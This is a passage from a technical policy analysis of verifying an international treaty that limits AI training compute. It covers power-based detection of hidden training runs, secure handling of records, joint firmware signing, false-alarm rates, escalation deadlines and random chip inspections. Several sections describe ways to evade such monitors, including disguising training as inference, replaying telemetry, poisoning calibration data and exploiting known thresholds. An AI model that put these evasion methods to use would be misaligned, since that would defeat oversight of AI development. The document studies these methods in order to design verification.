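More information about the declared work helps the Verifier a great deal. If it can re-run that work under the conditions it observed, it can narrow the range of energy the work could have used if declared honestly. With this and other restrictions, the hidden share fell to 5.9 percent in the most favourable case. At that share, the invented state would need about six and a half months to complete a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. The 10 percent in the example is therefore plausible only if the Verifier has much more information than a meter provides.

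Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place. A meter cannot confirm this, because a Prover could declare a harmless job, never run it and use the energy for something else. The compute balance therefore depends on the training transcripts and re-running described in the previous section.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Inspectors have long used a similar balance for nuclear material. They take a plant's opening stock, add arrivals, and subtract departures and the closing stock. They call the remainder "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when no one has diverted anything, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors therefore compare it with the uncertainty of the measurements.

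A small percentage error can still be a dangerous amount. A large reprocessing plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an uncertainty of 1 percent is 80 kilograms. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough for a bomb, so it relies on cameras and seals as well as the material balance. The invented state has the same problem, because an error of 10 percent of peak across its 20 sites adds up to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for three forbidden runs.

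The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when something has to be measured again, because computation leaves no stock behind. Plutonium is still there to remeasure unless someone has removed it. Baker and colleagues mention that the IAEA often responds to unclear findings by having a plant's whole stock measured afresh, which is slow and expensive but can settle the matter. If a meter on a set of chips failed in March, nobody can go back in April and measure what the chips did.

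Owners also have much more influence over the measurement than nuclear plants do, because a data centre can change its energy per operation with a software setting, while a gram of plutonium has the same mass whatever the plant does. Nuclear inspectors can reduce much of their uncertainty with better instruments, but the Verifier of AI chips has to restrict or observe how the owner operates. The Register's chip count is closer to nuclear accounting, because chips can be recounted just as plutonium can be remeasured.

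### Recognising training from its power use

A gap in the balance does not show what kind of work caused it. Software that classifies jobs could help distinguish unexplained training from unexplained inference, which is less worrying. Ansari reported in April that such software was 95 percent accurate, but that figure applied to cooperative owners. Researchers have since tested this kind of software against deliberate disguise.

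*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested a classifier on nine GPU models. It was 100 percent accurate on new, undisguised jobs when trained on data from all nine. When training jobs were disguised, its accuracy averaged 98.2 percent across 20 kinds of disguise but was only 42.6 percent on the hardest. The classifier's readings come from the GPU through software the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could replay readings from a permitted job.

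Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, closed that loophole by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, including idling. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Weight updates were especially recognisable because the chip mostly moves data during them rather than calculating, which changes the pattern of the current.

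They then tried four ways of making training look like inference. For three of them, a classifier trained on the other disguises caught at least 99 percent of cases. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, and adding a rule raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a state using them would lose time even if they worked.

These results are much better than the earlier literature suggested, but they come from one GPU, and a state would have years to develop better disguises. Installation could also be harder on other hardware, because the H200 in the experiment was a card with its own power cables, whereas many large servers mount eight chips on a shared board.

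A month contains about 518,000 five-second samples per chip. A classifier that was wrong 3 percent of the time would mislabel about 15,500 of them, so a Verifier should look for sustained patterns instead of reacting to single samples.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks a GPU's current against the work its owner declared. In principle, this could reveal an undeclared job, even one of a kind that no classifier had been trained on. The method resembles a third form of balance that Baker and colleagues propose, in which the Verifier counts only chip-hours whose power pattern fits a verified job. They warn that a Prover might compress a job into fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern.

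A meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm that a large training run creates in a data centre's total power use. It models one dominant job, either training or inference, against a background of smaller training runs. All of its power traces are simulated, so the method still needs to be tested at a real data centre, where several large jobs may run at once.

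## Who reads the logs and who holds the keys

Instruments that can detect hidden training can also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a chip, even with confidential computing switched on. Averaged readings are much safer. Precisely timed sensors can also give away the location of secret military sites. If several sensors record the same loud noise or electromagnetic pulse, someone can work out where the sensors are from the differences in arrival time.

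The logs expose more than the meters do. Weight snapshots and training transcripts reveal parts of the model and how the developer trained it, and inference records may include customers' medical details or classified intelligence. Rival states have reason to distrust a log because its readers could steal this information and whoever controls the chips' signing keys could falsify the log.

### How much an answer gives away

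The least revealing test returns one bit of information, a yes or no. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if each answer revealed one bit of the model, a Verifier receiving a thousand answers a day would need about 44 million years to copy it. Baker and colleagues consider outputs of a few kilobytes riskier, because they could reveal an algorithm or a small amount of training data.

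Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal valuable information if the Verifier chooses the question. Harack and colleagues discuss a secure comparison between a state's declared electricity grid and the Verifier's own estimate of it. A Verifier that entered carefully chosen estimates could learn where the largest power users are, and the Prover could learn how much the Verifier's spies already know. Both sides therefore need to examine the test software before it runs.

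### Where the records stay

In the simplest arrangement, the Prover keeps the records and deposits only their hashes with the Verifier. The Prover can't alter a record afterwards, but it can deposit the hash of a false record or claim to have lost a genuine one. The agreement would have to count a lost record as a failed check. The Verifier has almost nothing to leak, so the main danger of a leak comes from a hacker or a disloyal employee on the Prover's side.

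To reduce that danger, Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after a short time, perhaps days, if nobody has found a discrepancy. Large customers could also store their own data and submit it on request. Storing usage data is cheap, adding only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it with a large model.

Deleting records early makes later investigations much harder. If a whistleblower comes forward in June about work done in March, the Verifier will still have the hashes but no records to compare them with. As a compromise, the Verifier could pick a random sample of the deposited hashes, and the Prover would keep only the matching records. A violation spread over many records would probably leave traces in the sample.

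### A cluster that both sides guard

The parties could examine the records on a small computing cluster that both of them guard. In Baker and colleagues' version, the Verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The Prover controls the room around them by blocking radio signals, monitoring the cables and making sure that operators don't take out storage devices. The cluster's output could be limited to "consistent" or "not consistent".

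The Prover can't substitute different records, because the cluster checks them against the deposited hashes. The Verifier could cheat more easily, by reporting "not consistent" after an honest run, and a Prover that didn't know the tests would struggle to refute it. The retrofit design in the previous section deals with this by requiring three independent systems to agree. Leaks would probably come from a bribed operator or a signal that nobody thought to block, though bribery is already a risk in the Prover's own data centres.

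Harack and colleagues favour putting the cluster in a neutral country, since a host state could always seize the building by force. With several clusters in different countries, no single host could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions. Each party might also keep the right to wipe the cluster's memory unilaterally if someone attacked the site.

The Prover's chips could encrypt files sent there with one key from each side, so that neither side could read them alone. The Verifier would hand over its key after the checks, which gives it leverage over the Prover. If the invented state had used all its chips for 29 days on an approved model, the Verifier could deprive it of the whole result by withholding the key. Harack and colleagues see some value in that pressure because it encourages the Prover to clear up doubts quickly, though a Prover might reasonably call it blackmail.

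They think construction of a neutral data centre could start immediately. But they acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they doubt that any civilian AI data centre today could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Their approach depends heavily on whether these problems can be solved.

### Disclosure in stages or full access

A fixed test doesn't let the Verifier follow up on an anomaly. Disclosure in stages does, because it keeps the normal output small and expands it only after an anomaly. Baker and colleagues would first let the tests return more detail. More people could then read the Prover's declarations, starting with the Prover's own employees who know the work best. In the last stage, the Verifier would read the Prover's code directly, which gives up confidentiality.

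The Prover could use the early stages to prepare a cover story, although the deposited hashes limit which stories are possible. A dishonest Verifier could exaggerate small anomalies to reach the later stages. Each stage also adds people who could leak information.

Giving an international secretariat full access would leave the Prover the least room to cheat, but it would also put every member's most valuable secrets in one organisation, where one corrupt official or one successful hack could expose them all. Baker and colleagues think Provers may trust a third party more than a rival, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. Great powers seem unlikely to accept full access except in a severe crisis. They might accept a combination in which the Prover keeps the records, a jointly guarded cluster tests samples, and the Verifier sees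 more only after an anomaly.

### Who signs the firmware

All these arrangements protect records, but they don't ensure that a chip's records are accurate. Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, certifies which chips are genuine and publishes the list of approved measurements. If the US government could force the company to cooperate, chips in America could run firmware that left forbidden work out of the log, and chips in China could receive an update with a backdoor. Both would pass the signature checks. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

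Baker and colleagues conclude that the parties need a way to revoke a signing key that a chip designer has abused. Revocation is routine in cryptography, but someone has to notice the abuse first, and revoking a key that millions of chips rely on could disrupt honest owners too. Engineers can also search a chip for backdoors by stripping it layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so inspectors could examine only a sample of chips.

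If the secretariat held the keys, neither the chipmaker nor its government could sign firmware alone. But a thief who copied the secretariat's key could sign firmware for every member's chips. The secretariat would also need engineers who could understand the firmware. Otherwise, its signature would show only that the chipmaker had requested it. Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei let governments view source code in tightly controlled rooms, which is some precedent for the access these engineers would need.

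### Three of five signatures

Joint approval divides the power to sign among several parties. Suppose five parties each hold a key: rival states A and B, neutral states C and D, and the secretariat. New firmware needs signatures from any three of them, so neither rival can approve a backdoor or block a necessary repair alone.

The table compares this rule with others, on the assumption that each key has a 10 percent chance of being stolen in a given year and that each holder has a 10 percent chance of failing or refusing to sign a necessary update.

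| Signatures needed | Thieves get enough keys | Necessary update fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures also assume that the five parties act independently, which allies may not. If C and D usually side with A, the three of them can approve firmware that B considers dangerous. The rule could instead require approval from A, B and any one of the others. The risk of theft would then fall to 0.3 percent, but the risk of a failed update would rise to 19 percent. Each rival would also have a veto, so A could block the repair of a flaw it knew about in B's chips.

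The chips don't need to check three separate signatures, because a method called secret sharing can split a single key. Suppose the key is 7, and each holder gets one point on the curve

y = x² + 2x + 7

The points are (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three of them determine the curve and so its value at x = 0, which is 7. Infinitely many curves of this type pass through any two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a special arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key. Related methods let the holders produce a signature together without assembling the key in one place.

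Harack and colleagues suggest secret sharing for systems that license chips to operate. Baker and colleagues likewise mention approval by several parties as a safeguard when a verification tool can also disable chips.

Joint signing is harder to introduce on chips already in use, because their permanent start-up code accepts Nvidia's signature. The states could instead take joint control of the list of approved firmware. A chip would still start with firmware that only Nvidia had signed, but the Verifier would reject its attestation. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might misreport its own measurements, so this defence is incomplete.

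### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia for questioning about alleged backdoor security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by US experts that the chip could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Nvidia strongly denied that the chip had any backdoor.

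Nvidia's location-checking software raised the same suspicion. Before the software's release, TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that the regulator was concerned such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied this as well. The same report cited security specialists who believe location checks need not compromise the chip or its customers' data.

The dispute is good evidence that one side may reject a tool the other trusts, and that a manufacturer's denial won't settle the matter. But a summons is not evidence of a backdoor, and China has commercial reasons to cast doubt on American chips. CSIS points out that Beijing has used US export controls to justify investment in its own chipmakers.

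The suspicion also has a precedent. CSIS compares the case with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a plan backed by the US National Security Agency to build encryption into consumer devices and give the government access to the keys. European and Asian firms responded by marketing alternatives that promised more privacy.

### Devices outside the chip

Rivals wouldn't have to trust each other's AI chips if they could trust separate monitoring devices. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install such devices quickly, perhaps after several months of concentrated work. The devices don't have to be as fast as AI chips, so rivals could make them together in older chip factories.

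A monitoring device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all parties use the same simple, public design. The Prover could scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and the Verifier could put them in tamper-evident enclosures. The retrofit design requires even less trust, because both sides need to trust only a few optical parts.

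All of this depends on reliable chip tracking, because a device can only monitor the chips it is attached to. If the invented state secretly obtained 5,000 chips from a domestic manufacturer and put them in an undeclared building, every device at the 20 declared sites could work perfectly and still miss the violation. The rivals would still have to trust the count of chips, even though they would no longer have to trust the inside of each one. Baker and colleagues propose checking the count by following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

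### Secrecy rules for inspectors

Where automated tests leave doubts, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors examine agreed parts of the records inside the neutral data centre. The assessors' memories cannot be wiped afterwards. They could send out only one bit of information per judgement, possibly using a flag visible to both sides from outside the building.

An agreement might bar assessors from working for any state or major AI company for several years. At the extreme, assessors would live and work in isolated facilities for years, which seems unworkable in most cases. A more bearable option would be to show them the most sensitive records early in their service, so they could do less sensitive work while under travel restrictions.

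AI agents could take over some of this work. They could adapt their tests to what they found, as a human would, and the parties could erase their memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues (2025) were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough. A Prover would also want to know who had trained the agents.

Theft of trade secrets may be harder to prevent than theft of a whole model. An inspector from a country with its own AI industry could memorise a training method and take it to a company at home. Punishing the inspector would not make the method secret again, so limits on what inspectors see matter more than penalties. The choice of inspectors also matters, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

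Even the Register is sensitive, because its list of data-centre addresses could be used to choose targets in a war. A treaty could require states to use oversight data only to check compliance, but it would be very hard to prove that a military planner had read the list. States can at least reduce what oversight reveals by keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise.

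## From anomaly to enhanced scrutiny

Every closer look at a Prover's records reveals some confidential information, so the parties have to agree beforehand which discrepancies justify one. If the list is too short, a cheating state can refuse questions that might expose it, but a list that is too long will burden honest data centres with questions about routine faults such as blown fuses. An anomaly on the list is only a reason to investigate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* draws the comparison with nuclear safeguards, which treat anomalies the same way.

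### What counts as a trigger

The strength of a trigger depends on how much more often it occurs at cheating sites than at honest ones. The ranking and the innocent causes in this table are illustrative.

| Strength | Trigger | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Missing or late log entries | Network failure or power cut |
| Weak | Failed location check (slow reply or none) | Congested network, chip off for maintenance |
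| Moderate | Compute balance outside its error | Faulty meter, different ways of counting |
| Moderate | Firmware not on the approved list | Urgent security repair that the list does not yet include |
| Moderate | Weight snapshot with no matching transcript | Disk failure after a crashed job |
| Moderate | Unannounced transfer of chips | Faulty boards on their way to the manufacturer |
| Weak to strong | Report from a whistleblower or intelligence agency | Misunderstanding, grudge, misread satellite image |
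| Strong | Refused access | Fire, or secret military equipment in the same building |

The details of an anomaly can make it more or less suspicious. If all 5,000 chips at one of the invented state's sites go silent in the same minute, the likely cause is a power cut, which the grid operator can confirm. If the same 300 chips go silent every Friday night while the others keep reporting, it is much harder to think of an innocent explanation.

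A slow reply to a location check proves almost nothing, but a fast reply to a landmark server in the wrong city would be a strong trigger for enhanced scrutiny, since IAPS considers delay-based checks hard to falsify.

Hardware faults can also make a re-run disagree with the record. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, which found rates of up to one and up to 30 per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, the invented state's 100,000 chips would have about 26 errors a year. That many mismatches would be cause for concern if they all occurred in a single job, but not if they were isolated.

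Unannounced transfers and refused access differ from the other triggers because they can break the agreement whatever the motive. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, a planned transfer made without 14 days' notice is a breach even if it is harmless. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that in nuclear practice a refusal may be presumed to hide a substantive violation. A rule like this seems necessary, because otherwise a state could end any inquiry by refusing access.

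### Tips from insiders and intelligence agencies

A large AI project involves many people who might notice a false Declaration. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could know of a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

Money can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe a US programme in which people who report securities violations receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. Three whistleblowers received $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds.

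A state that watches its engineers could stop them from contacting the Verifier. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the Prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the Verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long the conversation took. Employees could also check the parts of the Declaration that concern their own work. If the Prover sent impostors, any of them could report the deception.

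Rewards may attract false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that the Verifier can confirm independently. This discourages lying but not honest mistakes, such as when an engineer reports an unfamiliar job without knowing that a manager has declared it under another name. Whistleblowers could also become scarcer as AI systems take over more engineering work, although people would probably still build and maintain the data centres.

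Intelligence agencies can find things that no employee reports. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a surge in chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need. The importer could be hiding a data centre, or it could be a distributor that plans to sell the chips abroad.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that agencies share information voluntarily and inconsistently, and that the documents they provide might be fake. An agency may also refuse to reveal its source, which makes its claim hard for an honest Prover to rebut. A reasonable rule would let the Verifier use a tip to open a case and decide where to inspect, but require it to gather its own evidence before making a finding.

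### False alarms at 1,000 sites

Suppose a Verifier tests 1,000 sites every week and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at an honest site. That makes 52,000 tests and about 520 false alarms a year. If the Verifier follows each alarm with a different test that has the same false-alarm rate, and the two tests' errors are independent, about five false alarms a year will remain.

Real tests often share causes of failure. A power failure, for example, can both interrupt the log and reset the meter. If power failures cause a fifth of each test's false alarms and always set off both tests, they will produce 104 double alarms a year, and coincidences between unrelated faults will add about three. That makes 107, compared with five if the two tests' false alarms were independent, so the follow-up test should use separate equipment with its own power supply.

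Violations are probably rare, which makes most single alarms false. Suppose one of the 1,000 sites cheats for four weeks in the year, and each test detects cheating 90% of the time.

| Evidence required | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 3.6 | 520 | 0.7% |
| Two independent tests | 3.2 | 5.2 | 38% |
| Two tests that share power failures | 3.2 | 107 | 3% |

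An accusation based on a single alarm would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. The alarm is still worth following up, because it raises the chance that the site is cheating that week from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 145.

Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of cheating than a single alarm. If the Verifier waits for three alarms in four weeks, it will catch the cheating site about 95 percent of the time, while an honest site will reach that threshold by chance only about once in six years. However, a broken meter may fail every week until someone replaces it, so repeated alarms don't rule out faulty equipment. Waiting four weeks is also risky because the invented state can finish a forbidden run in 29 days.

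There is little measured data on false alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a monitor learned the electric current patterns of one GPU during declared work and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive readings did not fit those patterns. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

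One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the rate it implies would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour on the hypothetical state's 100,000 chips. The Verifier would therefore have to combine readings from many chips before escalating. A large hidden run would affect readings from thousands of chips at once, whereas chance alarms would be scattered.

An agreement can also prevent some ambiguity. Baker describes how the START I arms treaty required different types of missile to have features that let inspectors tell them apart. Owners of AI chips could similarly announce maintenance beforehand and put training and inference in separate halls with separate meters.

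### What a stricter threshold misses

The Verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger discrepancy before it increases scrutiny, but it will then miss more violations. In this illustration, a site's weekly compute balance has a standard error of 10 percent of peak, and the errors follow a bell curve. A hidden job uses 20 percent of peak.

| False-alarm rate | Gap that sets off an alarm | False alarms a year at 1,000 sites | Chance of missing the hidden job in a given week |
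|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% of peak | 2,600 | 36% |
| 1% | 23% of peak | 520 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 31% of peak | 52 | 86% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent avoids 468 investigations a year but cuts the weekly chance of detection from 37 to 14 percent. The right threshold therefore depends on what an alarm leads to. Even 2,600 alarms a year across 1,000 sites are tolerable if each leads only to an automatic question that an engineer can answer in an hour, but 520 are far too many if each leads to a visit.

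Better use of the same readings can ease this trade-off. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests for training every five minutes with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which alone would give each honest site about three false alarms a day. To combine the results over time, the method first finds p, roughly the share of honest readings that look at least as suspicious as the new one. It then calculates

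e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the values of e as they come in. An average honest reading has a p of 0.5 and an e of about 0.7, so it lowers the product. A reading with a p of 0.01 has an e of 5. The Verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which takes five such readings in a row.

In simulations of 2,000 honest facilities over a day, this combined method gave three false alarms. The most effective disguise hid training from up to 73 percent of the individual tests, but the combined method still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. The simulated honest facilities may be more orderly than real ones, so a Verifier would need to calibrate the threshold on real sites.

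The Prover can cheat during calibration, because the recordings of honest work come from its own chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested this by adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data. The monitor then missed every reading from the best-hidden training run. It gave no extra alarms on honest work, so nothing seemed wrong. Inspectors can cause a similar failure by mistake if they set the threshold using a type of work that they left out of the data the monitor learns from.

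A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be broken. The Verifier can check by running a job that it knows to be training, but the job has to resemble the disguised training that the Verifier fears. Undisguised training is too easy a test, because the monitor still detected more than 99 percent of it in the experiment with 90 seconds of added training.

### Rules, scores and judgement

Under a fixed rule, four missed log entries in a row might lead to a query. Owners know what to expect, and the secretariat can show that it treats rivals alike. Diplomats also have little to lobby about once the rule is in force. But a cheating owner can skip three entries, report once, and start again without triggering a query.

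A combined score makes it harder for a state to avoid an inquiry by staying just under several separate limits. The Verifier might give two points for a gap in the log, three for an unexplained compute balance and four for a credible tip, and start an inquiry at five. The weights would be contentious, since a state with a large intelligence service would want tips to count for a lot and its rival would not. A simple sum would also count a power failure twice if it affected both the log and the meter.

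People can notice problems for which nobody wrote a rule. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. It is also hard to write laws that don't rely on judgement. The reporting duty in the Chip Security Act, as introduced, covers "credible evidence", according to CSIS, and somebody has to decide what is credible. But officials using their judgement may hesitate to question a powerful state or question its rival too eagerly.

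The least burdensome steps should probably follow fixed rules that no official can suspend. Scores can help staff decide which open cases to examine first. Decisions that expose secrets or send people to a site need human judgement, with written reasons that the other parties can challenge.

### Whether to publish the thresholds

Owners have to know their duties, such as how often a chip must report and how much notice a transfer requires. Whether to publish statistical thresholds is harder to decide, because publication would protect honest owners from arbitrary treatment but also let a cheating state calculate its risk of detection.

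If the hypothetical state knows that a gap of 23 percent of peak triggers an alarm, it could hide work at 5 percent of peak on every chip. It could then expect an alarm at any one site in only 3.4 percent of weeks, compared with 1 percent for a site with no hidden work. Hidden work at that level would complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in under eight months.

The Verifier could counter this by also setting a threshold for the state's total. If the errors at the 20 sites are independent, they partly cancel, and the total over four weeks has a standard error of about 1.1 percent of peak, so the hidden 5 percent would stand out. This doesn't work if the Verifier has misjudged the energy efficiency of all the chips in the same way, and Kimpson and colleagues show how much freedom an owner has over that efficiency.

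Lists of known exceptions carry a similar risk. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* notes that bulk inference and a GPU's own power management can both produce a regular rhythm like that of training. The Verifier could keep a list of these patterns for each site, as astronomers do for instrument noise in gravitational-wave searches. But an operator who knows the list can adjust a training run to match a pattern on it.

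Keeping thresholds secret helps only for a while, because a Prover can stage small faults and see which ones lead to queries. The Verifier could make this less informative by also sending queries at random. Secret thresholds would also make states suspect that the secretariat sets stricter ones for its opponents.

One illustrative compromise is to publish the duties and the target false-alarm rates, but only a hash of the exact thresholds. When the thresholds expire after a year, the secretariat publishes them too. Anyone can then check them against the hash to confirm that nobody changed them during a case.

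### Six steps with deadlines

Baker and colleagues propose a sequence of increasingly intrusive responses to ambiguous findings but give no timetable. The draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It sets some deadlines for cases where one state raises a concern about another. The procedure below borrows from both, and from Avellar and Grunewald, whose export-control proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy starts with cheap remote checks and moves to more expensive ones after an anomaly.

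| Step | Deadline, counted from the alarm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic query to the Prover | Sent within an hour, acknowledged within 36 hours | Acknowledgement from If Anyone Builds It, the rest illustrative |
| 2. Written explanation with evidence | Day 5 | Deadline from If Anyone Builds It, the demand for evidence illustrative |
| 3. More frequent logging, for example every hour | Starts on day 5, lasts up to 30 days | More intensive checking from Baker and colleagues, figures illustrative |
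| 4. Extra records and more detailed test results | Day 8 | More detailed results from Baker and colleagues, the rest illustrative |
| 5. Remote check, including live video | Day 10 | Video after an anomaly from Avellar and Grunewald, deadline illustrative |
| 6. Visit | Requested by day 13, access within 24 hours | Access time from If Anyone Builds It, the rest illustrative |

The automatic query should also suspend the deletion of relevant records, which might otherwise disappear within days.

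A written explanation is useful even if it is false, because inspectors can check its details. Baker recounts that Syria told the IAEA it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA cited the discrepancy in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

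Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions that some arms control agreements created as a way to handle honest misunderstandings. Experts who already know each other can often settle a technical question before it becomes a diplomatic dispute.

In steps 3 and 4, the Verifier concentrates on the suspicious area. It can sample more chips, re-run more of the declared work or interview more staff there than would be practical everywhere. Baker and colleagues add that the cost of these investigations gives the Prover a reason to keep its records in order.

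Avellar and Grunewald warn that video is easier to stage than a physical visit, and that AI can now produce synthetic footage. The Verifier should therefore direct the video tour. It could ask the operator to open a server chosen at random and have a chip inside sign a new random number. Someone relaying signatures from elsewhere could still pass this check, which is one reason for the visit in step 6. Visits take so much labour that Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports.

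An ordinary case should end well before then. Suppose the Verifier uses the loosest threshold from the earlier table, 16 percent of peak, and finds a gap of 20 percent at one of the invented state's sites. On day 3, the state explains that it left repeated forward passes out of its count, as in the earlier example of a compute balance. It submits the training settings on day 5, and the Verifier re-runs a short segment to confirm them. The corrected gap is 8 percent, which is below the threshold, so the case closes on day 8 without a site visit.

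If the suspicion is correct, the invented state's chips could complete almost half of a forbidden run in those fourteen days, so strong triggers should skip the early steps. For example, a fast reply from the wrong city could lead straight to a remote check, and a refusal of access could lead straight to a request for a visit.

In an extreme case, Baker and colleagues would let the Verifier demand that the Prover shut down some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, a full shutdown would cost the invented state about $4.8 million a day and would not affect hidden chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further by requiring chips that nobody can verify to be shut down even when nobody suspects cheating.

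### How a case closes

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It sets out what a state may do if its concern "is not resolved", but does not define when a concern is resolved. Without a definition, a hostile Verifier could keep a rival under enhanced scrutiny for years and learn a great deal about its AI industry. The rules below for deciding when a concern is resolved are illustrative.

Enhanced scrutiny ends most simply when the Verifier confirms an explanation for the anomaly. The Prover's word should not be enough. For example, a power cut will appear in the grid operator's records, and a manufacturer can confirm that it received faulty boards. Once the Verifier has such evidence, the extra logging stops and the Prover may delete the records it had to preserve.

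A site with an unexplained anomaly returns to routine monitoring if the closer checks reveal nothing and no related anomaly occurs for 90 days. The Verifier can extend this period only with new evidence and the approval of the agreement's governing council.

An investigation that finds nothing is still informative. In the earlier illustration, the chance that the site was cheating was about 1 in 145 after one alarm. If an investigation that detects cheating nine times in ten then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,400. That is still higher than the original 1 in 13,000, which is a good reason to watch the site for a few more months but not to punish anyone.

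If the evidence contradicts the Prover's explanation, or the Prover stops cooperating, the secretariat sends the case to the council for a decision on compliance, because more questions would only give the Prover time.

The Verifier should keep closed cases on file, because a state could commit many small violations and have a plausible excuse for each. Baker and colleagues would discourage this with partial penalties, but the Verifier first has to notice the pattern. If each site has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each week, an honest state with 20 sites should expect about ten false alarms a year. If the invented state has 30 alarms in a year, chance is very unlikely to explain them, and the Verifier should find out whether the state has unusually poor equipment or is hiding something.

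## Inspections by random sample and on suspicion

The Verifier has to inspect some declared chips at random as well as visiting sites after an anomaly, because an owner whose tampering had worked would have a log that showed no anomalies and would otherwise never be visited. A random sample can only include chips in the Register, so inspectors also need the right to visit places on suspicion, for example to look for a twenty-first site in the invented state or a closed hall at one of the 20 known sites.

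### How many chips to sample

A forbidden training run uses many chips at once. In Shavit's design, nearly all of them end up with either a weight snapshot from the run in their logs or damage from an attempt to prevent this. The Verifier has to find only one. Shavit calculates how many chips it must inspect:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

The symbols mean:

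- s: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p: the probability of detection that the Verifier wants
- H: the size of the training run, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP one chip can do in a day
- T: the length of the run, in days
- C: the total number of chips the Prover owns
- f: the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day
- T_m: the length of a monitoring period, in days
- e: the mathematical constant, about 2.718

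Suppose the hypothetical state spreads a run of 10^26 FLOP over a year, its chips save 0.1 snapshots a day, and each monitoring period lasts 30 days.

1. An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs H / (a × T), or about 3,170 chips.
2. The state has 100,000 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.17 percent chance of having taken part.
3. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent.
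4. One inspection therefore finds evidence about 3 percent of the time.
5. The chance that 75 inspections all find nothing is 0.97^75, or about 10 percent.

Inspecting about 75 chips a year, or six every 30 days, therefore gives a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Inspecting 150 raises the chance to 99 percent. Shavit assumes the chips work at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the more realistic figure used earlier for the invented state, the run would need about 7,900 chips, and inspecting 30 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching it.

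Small runs are much harder to catch. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the size of the run.

| Size of run | Chips needed for a year | Inspections a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 317 | 763 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,170 | 75 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 31,700 | 7 |

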